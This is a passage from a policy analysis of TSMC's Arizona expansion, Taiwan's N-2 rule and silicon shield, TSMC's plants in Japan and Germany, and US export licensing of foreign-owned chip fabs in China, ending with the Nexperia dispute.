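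Even the lower figure is only an intention, because TSMC has set no date for reaching it. The approvals it needs from Taiwan's economics ministry are a better guide to its firm plans. Between December 2020 and September 2026 the ministry approved seven applications worth $44 billion, about a sixth of the pledge, according to The Tribune's *Taiwan clears USD 44 billion in TSMC investments for United States expansion* (2026). Nearly half of that was for a wafer fab and a packaging plant approved in July 2026 (Han, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*, 2026). The comparison with the pledge is rough, because the Arizona subsidiary can also fund investment by borrowing and reinvesting its earnings.

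The other $221 billion is about three and a half times TSMC's capital budget for 2026. If the company spent a third of that budget in Arizona every year, it would finish in about 2037. TSMC expects its budgets to grow, so it could finish sooner.

### What Washington gave and what it demanded

In November 2024 the Biden administration finalised up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for TSMC's first three Arizona fabs, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The grants cover about a tenth of the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to spend.

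The CHIPS Act's tax credit is worth more than its grants. It let chipmakers claim back 25% of their spending on American fabs and equipment. Congress raised this to 35% in July 2025 but kept the condition that construction begin by the end of 2026. That deadline may help explain why TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab in December without naming a production date.

The second Trump administration has relied more on threats. Trump has accused Taiwan of "stealing" the American chip business, and at the December ceremony he credited his tariffs for TSMC's presence in Arizona. The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* credits Biden's grants instead. TSMC chose Phoenix in May 2020, before the grants or the threat of chip tariffs, though both probably affected how much it built there.

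The tariffs led to a trade deal between the United States and Taiwan in January 2026. Washington cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to support them with another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce later described the second sum as "additional Taiwan investment", which makes the promised investment sound twice as large as it was.

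The deal also ties chip tariffs to construction. According to the Commerce Department's January 2026 fact sheet, a Taiwanese company building an American fab can import chips equal to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the special tariff on semiconductors. Once the fab is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a fab designed for 20,000 wafers a month, TSMC could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month without the tariff during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The company therefore has a reason to keep starting new fabs.

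The US government has also considered taking shares in chipmakers. After it acquired a tenth of Intel in August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC executives had discussed handing back their subsidies if officials asked for a stake in their company too. An official told the newspaper that the administration had no plans to seek shares in companies that were increasing their American investment.

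In the 1970s, the economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain. An investor can negotiate good terms before it builds, but the host has more bargaining power once the plant is built. TSMC accepted grants from one administration, and the next one threatened it with tariffs when the first Phoenix fab was already running. A foundry in Abu Dhabi would face the same problem with a less predictable host.

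TSMC attributes the expansion to demand from its American customers. It would probably say this whether or not it was true, but North American companies do bring in about three-quarters of its revenue and have asked for more local production.

### Which fabs run, and for whom

Only one of the Phoenix fabs makes chips for customers so far. It has produced N4 chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The second building is complete, and workers are installing machines for N3. TSMC now expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of TSMC's October call with investors. By the end of the decade, the third fab should make chips on N2 and on A16, a variant of N2 that delivers power from the back of the chip.

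TSMC had begun early work on a fourth fab and the first packaging plant by April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). It also lists A14, the generation after N2, among the processes for Arizona, but without a date.

TSMC has both delayed and brought forward production at its Arizona fabs. It wanted to open the first in 2024, postponed it to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines, and then started production in late 2024. TSMC (2022) planned to start 3-nanometre production at the second fab in 2026, but by the spring of 2025 the date was 2028, according to Verdict. The company has since sped up its plans because of demand for AI chips.

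American companies get the chips. Apple expects more than 100 million from Phoenix in 2026, for iPhones, iPads, watches and other products. If all of them were the size of a phone processor, about 100 square millimetres, each wafer would hold roughly 640 chips, of which perhaps 575 would work, and Apple would need about 14,500 wafers a month. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Phoenix fabs would together make 600,000 wafers a year, or about 25,000 a month each. Apple's order could therefore take more than half the capacity of the only working fab, although smaller chips would need fewer wafers.

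AMD has tested its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Phoenix. It already sells the sixth generation and plans to make it in Phoenix at 2 nanometres. Nvidia's Blackwell dies still need packaging elsewhere. Amkor, an American packaging company that works with TSMC, plans to start production at a new plant near Phoenix in early 2028. TSMC has not announced which products its own packaging plant will handle or when.

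The American government has no share in the output, but it could get some in an emergency. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, the president can make companies in the United States fill defence orders before any others. The law covers a fab in Phoenix but not one in Taiwan.

### Yields, costs and staff

TSMC's Phoenix plant has shown that American workers can run an advanced fab, which had been in doubt. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, and the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes current yields as comparable. Both reports rely on TSMC, which doesn't publish its yields. But Apple and Nvidia probably wouldn't have kept placing orders if the fab wasted many more wafers than the plants in Taiwan.

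Chips cost more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan, though estimates of the difference vary. Lisa Su said in July 2025 that AMD's chips from Arizona would cost between 5% and 20% more. G. Dan Hutcheson estimated that year that TSMC's cost of processing a wafer is less than 10% higher in Arizona than in Taiwan. American wages are about three times as high as Taiwanese wages, but a modern fab is so automated that labour makes up less than 2% of the cost of a wafer.

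TSMC's accounts suggest a wider gap. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by about two percentage points in 2026. This reduction equals the overseas fabs' share of revenue multiplied by the difference between margins at home and abroad. If the overseas fabs brought in 10% of revenue, their margin would be 20 points lower than Taiwan's, or about 48%. If they brought in only 5%, it would be 40 points lower, or about 28%.

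Hutcheson's estimate accounts for only about three of those points. A wafer that sells for $100 costs TSMC about $32 to make in Taiwan and would cost about $35 in Arizona. Most of the rest probably comes from the plants being new, because TSMC writes off its machines over a few years and the second Phoenix fab has expenses but no sales. Each plant's costs should therefore fall as it ages, but TSMC expects the reduction to widen over the next few years because it will keep opening new plants.

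TSMC had difficulty staffing its Arizona site. It sent newly hired American engineers to its fabs in Tainan for a year or more of training and brought experienced Taiwanese workers to Phoenix. In 2023 Arizona's construction unions tried to block visas for about 500 more Taiwanese workers, whom the company wanted to install machines. The two sides reached an agreement that December. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. Some former employees have since sued, alleging that TSMC favours Taiwanese staff and Mandarin speakers.

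TSMC now employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona and forecasts 18,000 jobs at the completed site. It can't fill most of those jobs from Taiwan, where its 13 new plants need people too. Large numbers of Americans will therefore learn to run and repair these processes, probably more than in any other country outside Taiwan. If TSMC left Phoenix, many of them would stay, and Intel or another American company could hire them, whereas Abu Dhabi would have no such pool of trained workers.

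### The N-2 rule and the Arizona schedule

Taiwan's main safeguard against losing its lead is the N-2 rule, which keeps plants abroad two generations behind the newest generation at home (N). Ministers have stated the rule publicly, and officials apply it when TSMC asks for permission to invest abroad.

In early 2025 Taiwan's government seemed ready to let newer processes go abroad, according to TechPowerUp. Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported that by May the government was planning tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on foreign chip investments. Officials were then discussing a gap of one generation (N-1), and later that year they moved to a gap of two (N-2).

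The second fab at Kumamoto, in Japan, shows that the ministry's approvals cover a particular process as well as a sum of money. In June 2024 the ministry authorised $5.26 billion for a plant that would make chips at 6 to 12 nanometres. When TSMC decided to make 3-nanometre chips there instead, it had to apply again, and the ministry agreed on 31 March 2026 (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*).

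Whether the Arizona schedule complies with the N-2 rule depends on how officials count. TSMC groups its nodes into families: N5 with N4, then N3, then N2 with A16, then A14. A new family enters risk production, a trial stage, about a year before volume production. Arizona is further behind if officials define N as the family in risk production rather than the newest one in volume production.

| Process abroad | Start | Generations behind volume production in Taiwan | Generations behind trials in Taiwan |
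|---|---|---|---|
| N4 in Phoenix | Late 2024 | 1 | 2 |
| N3 in Phoenix | Third quarter of 2027 | 1 | 2 |
| N3 in Kumamoto | 2028 | 1, or 2 once A14 starts | 2 |
| N2 and A16 in Phoenix | By the end of the decade | 1 | 1 or 2 |

Each new process in Phoenix starts one generation too early for the N-2 rule if officials count back from the newest process in volume production. If they count back from the newest process in trial production, N4 and N3 comply and N2 is borderline. The ministry has let the N3 fab go ahead, so it either uses the more lenient count or treats N-2 as a flexible goal.

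According to People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局*, Trump claimed at the ceremony that the fifth fab would make the world's first 1.4-nanometre chips, which would break the rule under any way of counting. TSMC plans to start making these chips, which it calls A14, in Taiwan in 2028. It has introduced a new family every two and a half to three years since 2020, so two more after A14 would take until about 2033 or 2034. If trials count, the date would be about a year earlier.

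The fifth fab could be ready well before then. By Wei's estimate, construction and ramp-up usually take three to five years, so the fab would reach full production between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. TSMC could start it with N2 or A16 and convert it later, or Taipei could relax the rule.

After the July pledge, Taiwan's cabinet promised to keep TSMC's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The economics ministry's three priorities are for Taiwan to keep the largest capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete supply chain. TSMC's foreign plants could be just one generation behind its Taiwanese plants without conflicting with any of these priorities.

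The rule also restricts TSMC less than it seems, because the company would start new processes in Taiwan anyway. It matters in the few years after a process starts there, when American customers want local supply and TSMC is willing to provide it. Wei told investors in October 2025 that he wanted to bring N2 and newer processes to Arizona faster, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*.

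### The silicon shield, step by step

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The argument behind the phrase depends on several claims, some much stronger than others.

1. Other countries cannot quickly replace Taiwan's chips. This is true for now, because Taiwan has most of the world's advanced capacity and a new fab takes years.
2. A war would stop the fabs. This is very likely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad.
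3. China would lose so much that it would hesitate. This has become weaker. American controls already stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, and customers in China provide less than a tenth of its revenue. Chinese factories still assemble phones and computers around TSMC's processors, so the loss would hurt, but Beijing might accept it for the sake of a territorial claim.
4. The United States would defend Taiwan to protect the supply. Nobody can test this in advance. American interest in the island is older than its chip industry's dominance: in 1996, when TSMC was still a modest company, Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in response to Chinese missile tests.
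5. Plants abroad make American help less likely. Taiwanese critics of relocation rely most on this claim.

Ma Ying-jeou, a former president from the opposition Kuomintang, accused Taiwan's government in March 2025 of selling TSMC to Trump as a "protection fee". Eric Chu, then the party's chairman, warned that October against hollowing out the silicon shield. Other critics joked that the company's name would soon begin with "American" instead of "Taiwan".

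President Lai Ching-te answered Ma within two days, in a joint appearance with Wei. He said Washington had not pressed Taiwan over the investment and presented it as a way for Taiwanese industry to grow abroad without shrinking at home. Katie Hobbs, the governor of Arizona, said the project would "strengthen bilateral ties" (Bodeen, 2025).

The Stimson Center thinks that building together could strengthen the shield, since American companies that invest heavily in AI will need Taiwan even more. It also acknowledges that the Trump administration's pressure has damaged Taiwanese trust. Its argument is persuasive for the next few years, when Taiwan will still make most of these chips, but less so for the late 2030s, when American companies might depend on TSMC without depending on Taiwan.

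Lutnick has reversed the shield argument, saying in September 2025 that the United States could not protect Taiwan if it had to fetch its chips from there during a war. He proposed that each country make half of the chips America needs. His concern about wartime supply has some merit, because American weapons and military computers need chips. In January 2026 he went further and told CNBC that Taiwan had to keep Trump happy because the president was "the key to protecting them".

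This offered little comfort to Taiwanese people who had hoped that chips would guarantee American help. Lutnick described protection as one president's decision, and a fab in Phoenix will outlast any presidency. Taiwan risks a friendly host losing interest in it once the host has the plant, whereas critics of building in the Emirates fear that the host will move closer to a rival.

Refusing to build would also have been risky. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, and American goodwill matters to it every year, whereas relocating chipmaking will take more than a decade. Lai's policy is reasonable if Taiwan uses that time to strengthen its defences; otherwise, Ma's warning is more convincing.

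### Two versions of the 40% target

Lutnick said in January that the United States wanted to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to America during Trump's term. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who had negotiated the trade deal, called this "impossible" in February. She argued that Taiwan had built its network of chip companies over decades and could not move it.

The Stimson Center instead describes the goal as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants, a version Lutnick himself used in December 2026. TSMC could meet this goal while moving much less than 40% of its capacity.

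According to the City of Phoenix, about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona when the announced fabs are complete. North American customers account for three-quarters of TSMC's overall sales. If they buy the same share of these advanced chips, the Arizona fabs would cover 40% of their orders. Washington could then reach its target without forcing Taipei to drop its refusal.

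It could not do so by January 2029, when Trump's term ends. TSMC took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and about 69% of its wafer revenue came from nodes of 5 nanometres and below. At an average of $20,000 a wafer, that share is roughly 540,000 wafers a month. The true number is somewhat lower because the $46.7 billion includes packaging. The first two Phoenix fabs would make about 50,000 wafers a month, or 9% of TSMC's output at these nodes, which would cover about 12% of American orders. If TSMC's output is only 400,000 wafers, they would cover 17%. Intel's American fabs and Samsung's new plant in Texas would add to the domestic supply, but TSMC alone would be far short of 40%.

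### Kumamoto and Dresden

Japan and Germany invited TSMC mainly to supply their car and electronics industries. In both countries TSMC brought in customers as part-owners.

| | Phoenix | Kumamoto | Dresden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | TSMC | TSMC, with Sony, Denso and Toyota | TSMC 70%; Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each |
| Processes | N4 now, N3 in 2027 | 12–28 nm now, N3 in 2028 | 12–28 nm, planned from late 2027 |
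| Public money | Up to $6.6 billion in grants, $5 billion in loans, and a tax credit | Up to ¥1.2 trillion (about $8 billion) for two fabs | €5 billion, about half the cost |
| Claim on chips in a shortage | Priority for defence orders | Owner must try to raise output | Owner must accept priority orders |

Japan's subsidy requires the Kumamoto plant to keep producing for at least ten years. The European Commission approved German aid for the Dresden plant in August 2024 on condition that it accept priority orders in a supply crisis, share unexpectedly high profits with the German state, and give smaller companies and universities access. These terms specify who gets the chips in more detail than anything known about the Emirati talks. Japan and Germany could insist on them because they were paying a large part of the cost and local companies had orders to place.

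TSMC now plans to make more than car chips at Kumamoto. In February 2026, Wei told Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that TSMC had decided to move the second fab to 3 nanometres because of demand for AI. The fab should start production in 2028 and make 15,000 wafers a month. If it made only large accelerator dies, with the same yield and two-die design assumed in the earlier estimate for an Emirati plant, it could supply about 3.5 million accelerators a year, seven times the import quota that the Emirates received in 2025.

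The upgrade caused far less alarm than Abu Dhabi did. Japan hosts American troops, has its own controls on chipmaking tools and regards a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a threat to itself. That closeness also puts the plant at risk, because Kumamoto is on Kyushu, within range of Chinese missiles, and a war over Taiwan could easily spread to Japan. The plant is a better hedge against an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan than against a regional war.

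Germany's case is less clear-cut because Huawei supplied much of its 5G network, and ties to Huawei also troubled American officials in the Emirates. In 2024 the German government gave phone companies until 2029 to remove Huawei's network management software. The Dresden plant still went ahead. Its processes are at least three generations older than TSMC's newest, and Chinese companies already make chips at those nodes in quantity, so a rival would gain less from it.

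### How far the plants reduce dependence on Taiwan

In May 2024, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, forecast that Taiwan's share of world capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres would fall from 69% in 2022 to 47% in 2032, while the American share would rise from almost nothing to 28%. Taiwan's share is higher at the leading edge, which is only part of that category. The forecast predates the $200 billion that TSMC has added to its Arizona pledge and the 13 plants it is building in Taiwan.

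TSMC first said in 2025, when its pledge was $165 billion, that 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in Arizona. The City of Phoenix still gave that share after the pledge had grown by $100 billion. Taiwan would keep most of the rest, along with the newest process. The Phoenix Business Journal reported in April that construction under the $165 billion plan already extended beyond 2030.

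A blockade of Taiwan in 2029 would still cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. If TSMC carries out its plans and Arizona also has enough packaging and memory, American fabs could probably meet the needs of the armed forces and a good part of the AI companies' demand by the mid-2030s. A blockade then would still cause a severe shortage, but the United States might be able to endure it for some time.

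Research will move abroad more slowly than production. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and is preparing another site near Hsinchu, where the first of three fabs should open in 2030 and a later one should make chips more advanced than A14, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC, chip oltre 1,4 nanometri*. If Taiwan were cut off, the engineers in Phoenix could keep making the chips they already knew how to make, but they would need years to develop the next process themselves.

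## Foreign-owned chip plants in China

No government has yet fallen out with Washington after winning one of TSMC's new plants, but China did so while hosting older foreign plants. In October 2022, the United States began restricting the machines that four large foreign-owned fabs in China depend on. Samsung owns one of them, TSMC another and SK Hynix the other two, and all four had been running for years. Supporters of a plant in Abu Dhabi argue that outsiders could control it by withholding parts and engineers, and the plants in China show how far that kind of control works.

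### Why the companies built there

SK Hynix has been in China longest. The company, then called Hynix, opened its plant in Wuxi, near Shanghai, in 2006 with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. The plant makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Chinese authorities helped pay for the plant, and chips made there avoided the heavy duties that the United States and the European Union had imposed on Hynix's Korean-made memory in 2003.

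Samsung opened its plant in Xi'an in 2014 to make NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps data without power. By then, factories in China were assembling most of the world's phones and computers, so Samsung was moving closer to its customers. TSMC also wanted to be near its customers when it opened its Nanjing plant in 2018, because Chinese chip designers such as Huawei were growing fast. Taiwan's government approved the plant on condition that its process was at least one generation behind those TSMC used in Taiwan.

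SK Hynix bought its Dalian plant from Intel, which opened it in 2010 and later converted it to NAND production. In 2020 SK Hynix agreed to buy Intel's NAND business, now called Solidigm, for $9 billion, and it completed the purchase in two stages, in December 2021 and March 2025.

| Plant | Owner | Main products | Share of the owner's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | About 40% of its DRAM |
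| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND with 192 layers | About 20% of its NAND |
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND with about 200 layers | About 40% of its NAND |
| Nanjing | TSMC | Logic chips at 16 nm and older nodes | 2.4% of its revenue in 2024 |

The figures for Xi'an and the layer counts come from The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, and the Nanjing figures come from heise's *Fab in China*. The shares for Wuxi and Dalian are rough estimates from the Korean press. None of the plants makes AI accelerators, and Samsung and SK Hynix make their high-bandwidth memory in South Korea. But both companies depend heavily on their Chinese plants, while losing Nanjing would have little effect on TSMC.

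### From open-ended permission to annual licences

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for chipmaking tools going to any fab in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND with 128 layers or more. It also restricted Americans, including engineers who service the tools, from supporting such fabs. Because the thresholds also covered foreign-owned plants, BIS gave their owners temporary waivers within days.

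In October 2023 BIS replaced the Korean companies' waivers with a more durable permission, validated end-user (VEU) status. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that BIS worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies. TSMC's Nanjing plant later received the same status.

BIS created the VEU programme in 2007. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, among others, approves a named company, its sites and a list of items. Suppliers can then ship those items to those sites without applying for a licence each time. The approval has no expiry date, which suits a fab that orders parts constantly and plans its equipment years ahead.

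The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can withdraw validated end-user status much faster than a company can move a fab. On 29 August 2025 it announced that it would remove the Korean companies' plants from the programme, which it described as a loophole. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on 2 September and took effect 120 days later, on 31 December. US law allowed BIS to issue the rule without prior notice or public comment. The rule still lists the Dalian plant under Intel's name.

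TSMC learned separately that Nanjing would lose its exemption on the same day, according to a company statement in The Japan Times (2025). Its annual report had already warned investors that the exemption could end at any time. Shareholders reacted mildly, according to heise, which makes sense because Nanjing contributes little to TSMC's revenue.

BIS expected the revocations to produce about 1,000 extra licence applications a year from suppliers to the Korean-owned plants. But at the end of December 2025 it gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, and on 1 January TSMC confirmed that it had a similar licence for its Nanjing plant. According to Taiwan News, TSMC's licence covers the whole plant, so its vendors don't need their own. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* is therefore misleading where it describes the new system as explicit approval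 of every shipment.

The annual licences are still much more restrictive than VEU status. They limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrading the plants' technology or expanding their capacity (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). Washington now decides each year whether a plant can keep running normally, so its owner can't plan more than a year ahead.

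### The position for 2027

The 2026 licences expire at the end of the year. In early November SK Hynix was still negotiating a 2027 licence for equipment to maintain the Dalian plant, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). By 5 December none of the three companies had announced a 2027 licence. BIS has said since August 2025 that it intends to let the foreign companies operate their existing fabs, so renewal is likely, but the terms are uncertain.

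The main dispute is over what counts as an upgrade. Samsung is converting lines at its Xi'an plant from memory chips with about 200 layers to chips with 286. It aims to process 5,000 wafers a month on the new lines in December 2026 and 40,000 by December 2027, according to The Straits Times. Samsung says the work complies with American rules and adds no capacity. The capacity claim may be true if capacity is measured in wafers, but 286-layer chips could store about 43% more data than 200-layer chips on the same wafer area.

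SK Hynix wants to raise the layer count at Dalian from 192 to 240 or more. One person familiar with its plans told Reuters that the company already has permission for up to 240. This seems to conflict with the stated American policy against upgrades. Either BIS granted exceptions or it interprets its policy loosely, and Reuters couldn't establish how many of the necessary tools BIS had licensed.

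Samsung and SK Hynix are raising their spending on equipment for their Chinese plants through 2027 as access to Western tools becomes less predictable, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). Short licences therefore unintentionally give companies that fear losing access a reason to install as much equipment as they can while they still have permission.

Solidigm wants to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and to use higher output at Dalian to help pay for them. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* reports that Solidigm has an empty cleanroom at Dalian, built in 2023, and that the company argues filling it with machines would not add capacity. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS has refused to allow American tools for upgrades or expansion, although the Commerce Department has not formally denied the licence.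 SK Hynix would also need the Treasury to waive its restrictions on investment in China.

The dispute shows that Washington has goals other than keeping tools out of China. Solidigm's executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August, and the officials at first seemed eager to find a solution because they wanted the New York plants. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that American policy puts heavy costs on the companies whose investment it needs. Lee notes that China's state-run Global Times has urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. A company in TSMC's position could similarly offer to invest in Arizona in exchange for easier terms on a plant in Abu Dhabi.

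Congress may tighten the rules further. On 3 December 2026 the last senior lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would restrict most of the remaining deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older type than EUV, and press allied governments to adopt the same controls. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that toolmakers get American permission. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill, which almost always passes.

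The act would also add to the burden on the Korean plants, but it could protect their owners by slowing Chinese memory makers, according to a Korean business report, *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026).

### How a fab runs down

Washington has never cut the foreign-owned plants off completely, so the best evidence of what a full cutoff would do comes from Chinese companies under stricter controls. According to TrendForce, chipmaking machines need regular calibration, replacement of worn parts, software updates, repairs and visits from the maker's engineers. Without this support, the machines drift out of adjustment, yields fall and plants spend more time on repairs.

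SMIC, China's largest foundry, had this trouble in 2025. American vendors could not service its most advanced equipment, so its own engineers did the work, some without formal qualifications for it. After a mishap during annual maintenance and problems with newly installed tools, SMIC warned that second-quarter revenue could fall by up to 6%, according to Notebookcheck. That would be about $135 million, based on first-quarter revenue of $2.247 billion. Revenue actually fell by less than 2%, so poor servicing cost SMIC money but came nowhere near stopping it.

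How long a fab could run on its stocks depends on what it runs out of first. Photoresist, the light-sensitive film, spoils within about a year, so no fab can store several years' supply. When Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea in July 2019, press estimates of Korean chipmakers' stocks ranged from about one to three months. Spare parts keep much longer, and a fab can strip some machines to repair others.

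To see how much difference stripping makes, suppose a fab has 20 scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns, and each one has a breakdown that requires an imported part every two years on average.

1. **Running on stock.** The fab needs about ten parts a year. If it has ten of the right ones in store, it loses nothing for a year.
2. **No parts and no stripping.** Each breakdown then removes a scanner for good. The number still working falls by a factor of e^(−0.5t) after t years, so half are gone in about 1.4 years.
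3. **Stripping broken machines.** If each scrapped scanner supplies parts for four repairs, the fab loses one machine for every five breakdowns. The factor becomes e^(−0.1t), and half the scanners are still working after almost seven years.

The breakdown rate and the number of repairs are assumptions, and a real fab would decline faster because it needs many types of machine and the scarcest one limits its output. But the gap between 1.4 and seven years explains why Chinese fabs have lasted. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that their stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. Chinese fabs can also buy parts from a growing domestic industry. A single fab in Abu Dhabi would have no nearby fabs to borrow from, so it would run down much faster unless China helped.

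Refusing to license upgrades works more slowly and affects memory more than logic. SK Hynix sells NAND with up to 321 layers outside China, and a 192-layer wafer from Dalian holds about 60% as much data per unit area. Tom's Hardware expects that without new equipment the Korean companies' Chinese fabs would lose commercial appeal within several years. The Nanjing plant can last longer without upgrades, because makers of cars and appliances buy 16- and 28-nanometre logic chips for many years. Accelerator designers would move from a 3-nanometre plant to newer nodes fairly soon, but the plant could keep making less demanding chips.

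### Switching machines off from abroad

Bloomberg reported in May 2024, in an article also published by TechCentral (2024), that ASML and TSMC can disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invades Taiwan. American officials had raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. Neither company has publicly explained how this would work, and nobody is known to have done it.

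More is public about how ASML tracks its EUV machines. In 2026, after Howard Lutnick suggested that one might have reached China, ASML circulated a document in Washington listing 314 machines in use and 26 out of service, none of them in China. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that ASML says it can automatically detect any loss of connection and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. American officials remained sceptical but published no evidence that a machine was missing. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that many industry experts thought the transfer of a whole machine very unlikely, though some believed that components could have got through.

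None of this helps Washington at the four plants in China, because they have no EUV machines. SK Hynix once planned to install some at Wuxi, but American officials objected. In early 2024 the Korean press reported that SK Hynix planned instead to do most of the work on its newer DRAM in Wuxi and fly the wafers to South Korea and back for the EUV step. Under that plan, if China took over the Wuxi plant, it would get a production line without its most important step. TSMC could try the same with a Gulf plant, but its 3-nanometre process uses EUV for many layers, and moving wafers back and forth for each would be impractical.

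A Gulf plant making 3- or 4-nanometre chips would have EUV machines on site, which ASML could presumably disable. This would be a stronger check than any Washington has in China, because the plant could not finish any advanced chips without working EUV machines. However, the decision would lie partly with ASML and the Dutch government, and disabling the machines, like withdrawing engineers, would be too drastic a response to minor violations.

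### What stays in the host country

Once a fab's machines are in place, most of the owner's money is in the host country, along with the buildings, the power supply and most of the staff. If Samsung left Xi'an, thousands of people with experience making NAND would remain in the same country as Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), Samsung's most ambitious Chinese competitor.

YMTC has grown quickly even though the United States put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022. Its share of the Chinese NAND market rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung's 33.5%, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in The Straits Times. Most of its products have 160 or 232 layers, but it makes a small number of 294-layer chips, more than Samsung's current 286. Some of its success comes from Chinese buyers who prefer a domestic supplier, but it has still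 shown that a company with machines, trained engineers and a large home market can make progress without normal access to American tools.

McGuire (2025), by contrast, argues in testimony to Congress that American controls on foreign-made equipment have worked, and that Washington should end the exemptions for key allies until their own controls match. The strongest support for his view comes from the most advanced logic chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to push DUV machines to their limit to make AI processors. Industry insiders in the Hindustan Times article put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%.

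The article argues that the MATCH Act would do more harm than good. One lithography specialist predicts that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to build its own. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in the country has already risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China was trying to replace foreign tools well before the controls, so not all of that growth is a response to American policy.

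The effect of pressure on foreign-owned plants in China depends on how severe it is. Under mild pressure, a friendly owner stays in charge and has every reason to guard its secrets from Chinese rivals. Severe pressure might make the owner sell, most likely to a Chinese buyer. If an owner withdrew from a plant in the Emirates, the host would benefit less than China would, because it would have fewer trained locals and no domestic rival ready to take over. But the machines would still be there, and a Chinese company might offer to run them.

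### Nexperia and the fight over Dongguan

The Nexperia dispute reversed the usual roles, because a Chinese company owned a European chipmaker. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that sell for a few cents and go into almost every car. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, and its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packaged about 70% of its output.

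In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its trade blacklist. According to court documents, American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to be exempt from related restrictions. On 29 September BIS extended the blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, including Nexperia.

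The next day the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used in this way. The law let him block or reverse company decisions that threatened Dutch and European supplies, but it did not transfer ownership. On 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's shares under independent management. Nexperia's other managers had accused him of ordering far more wafers than the company needed from another business he controlled in Shanghai.

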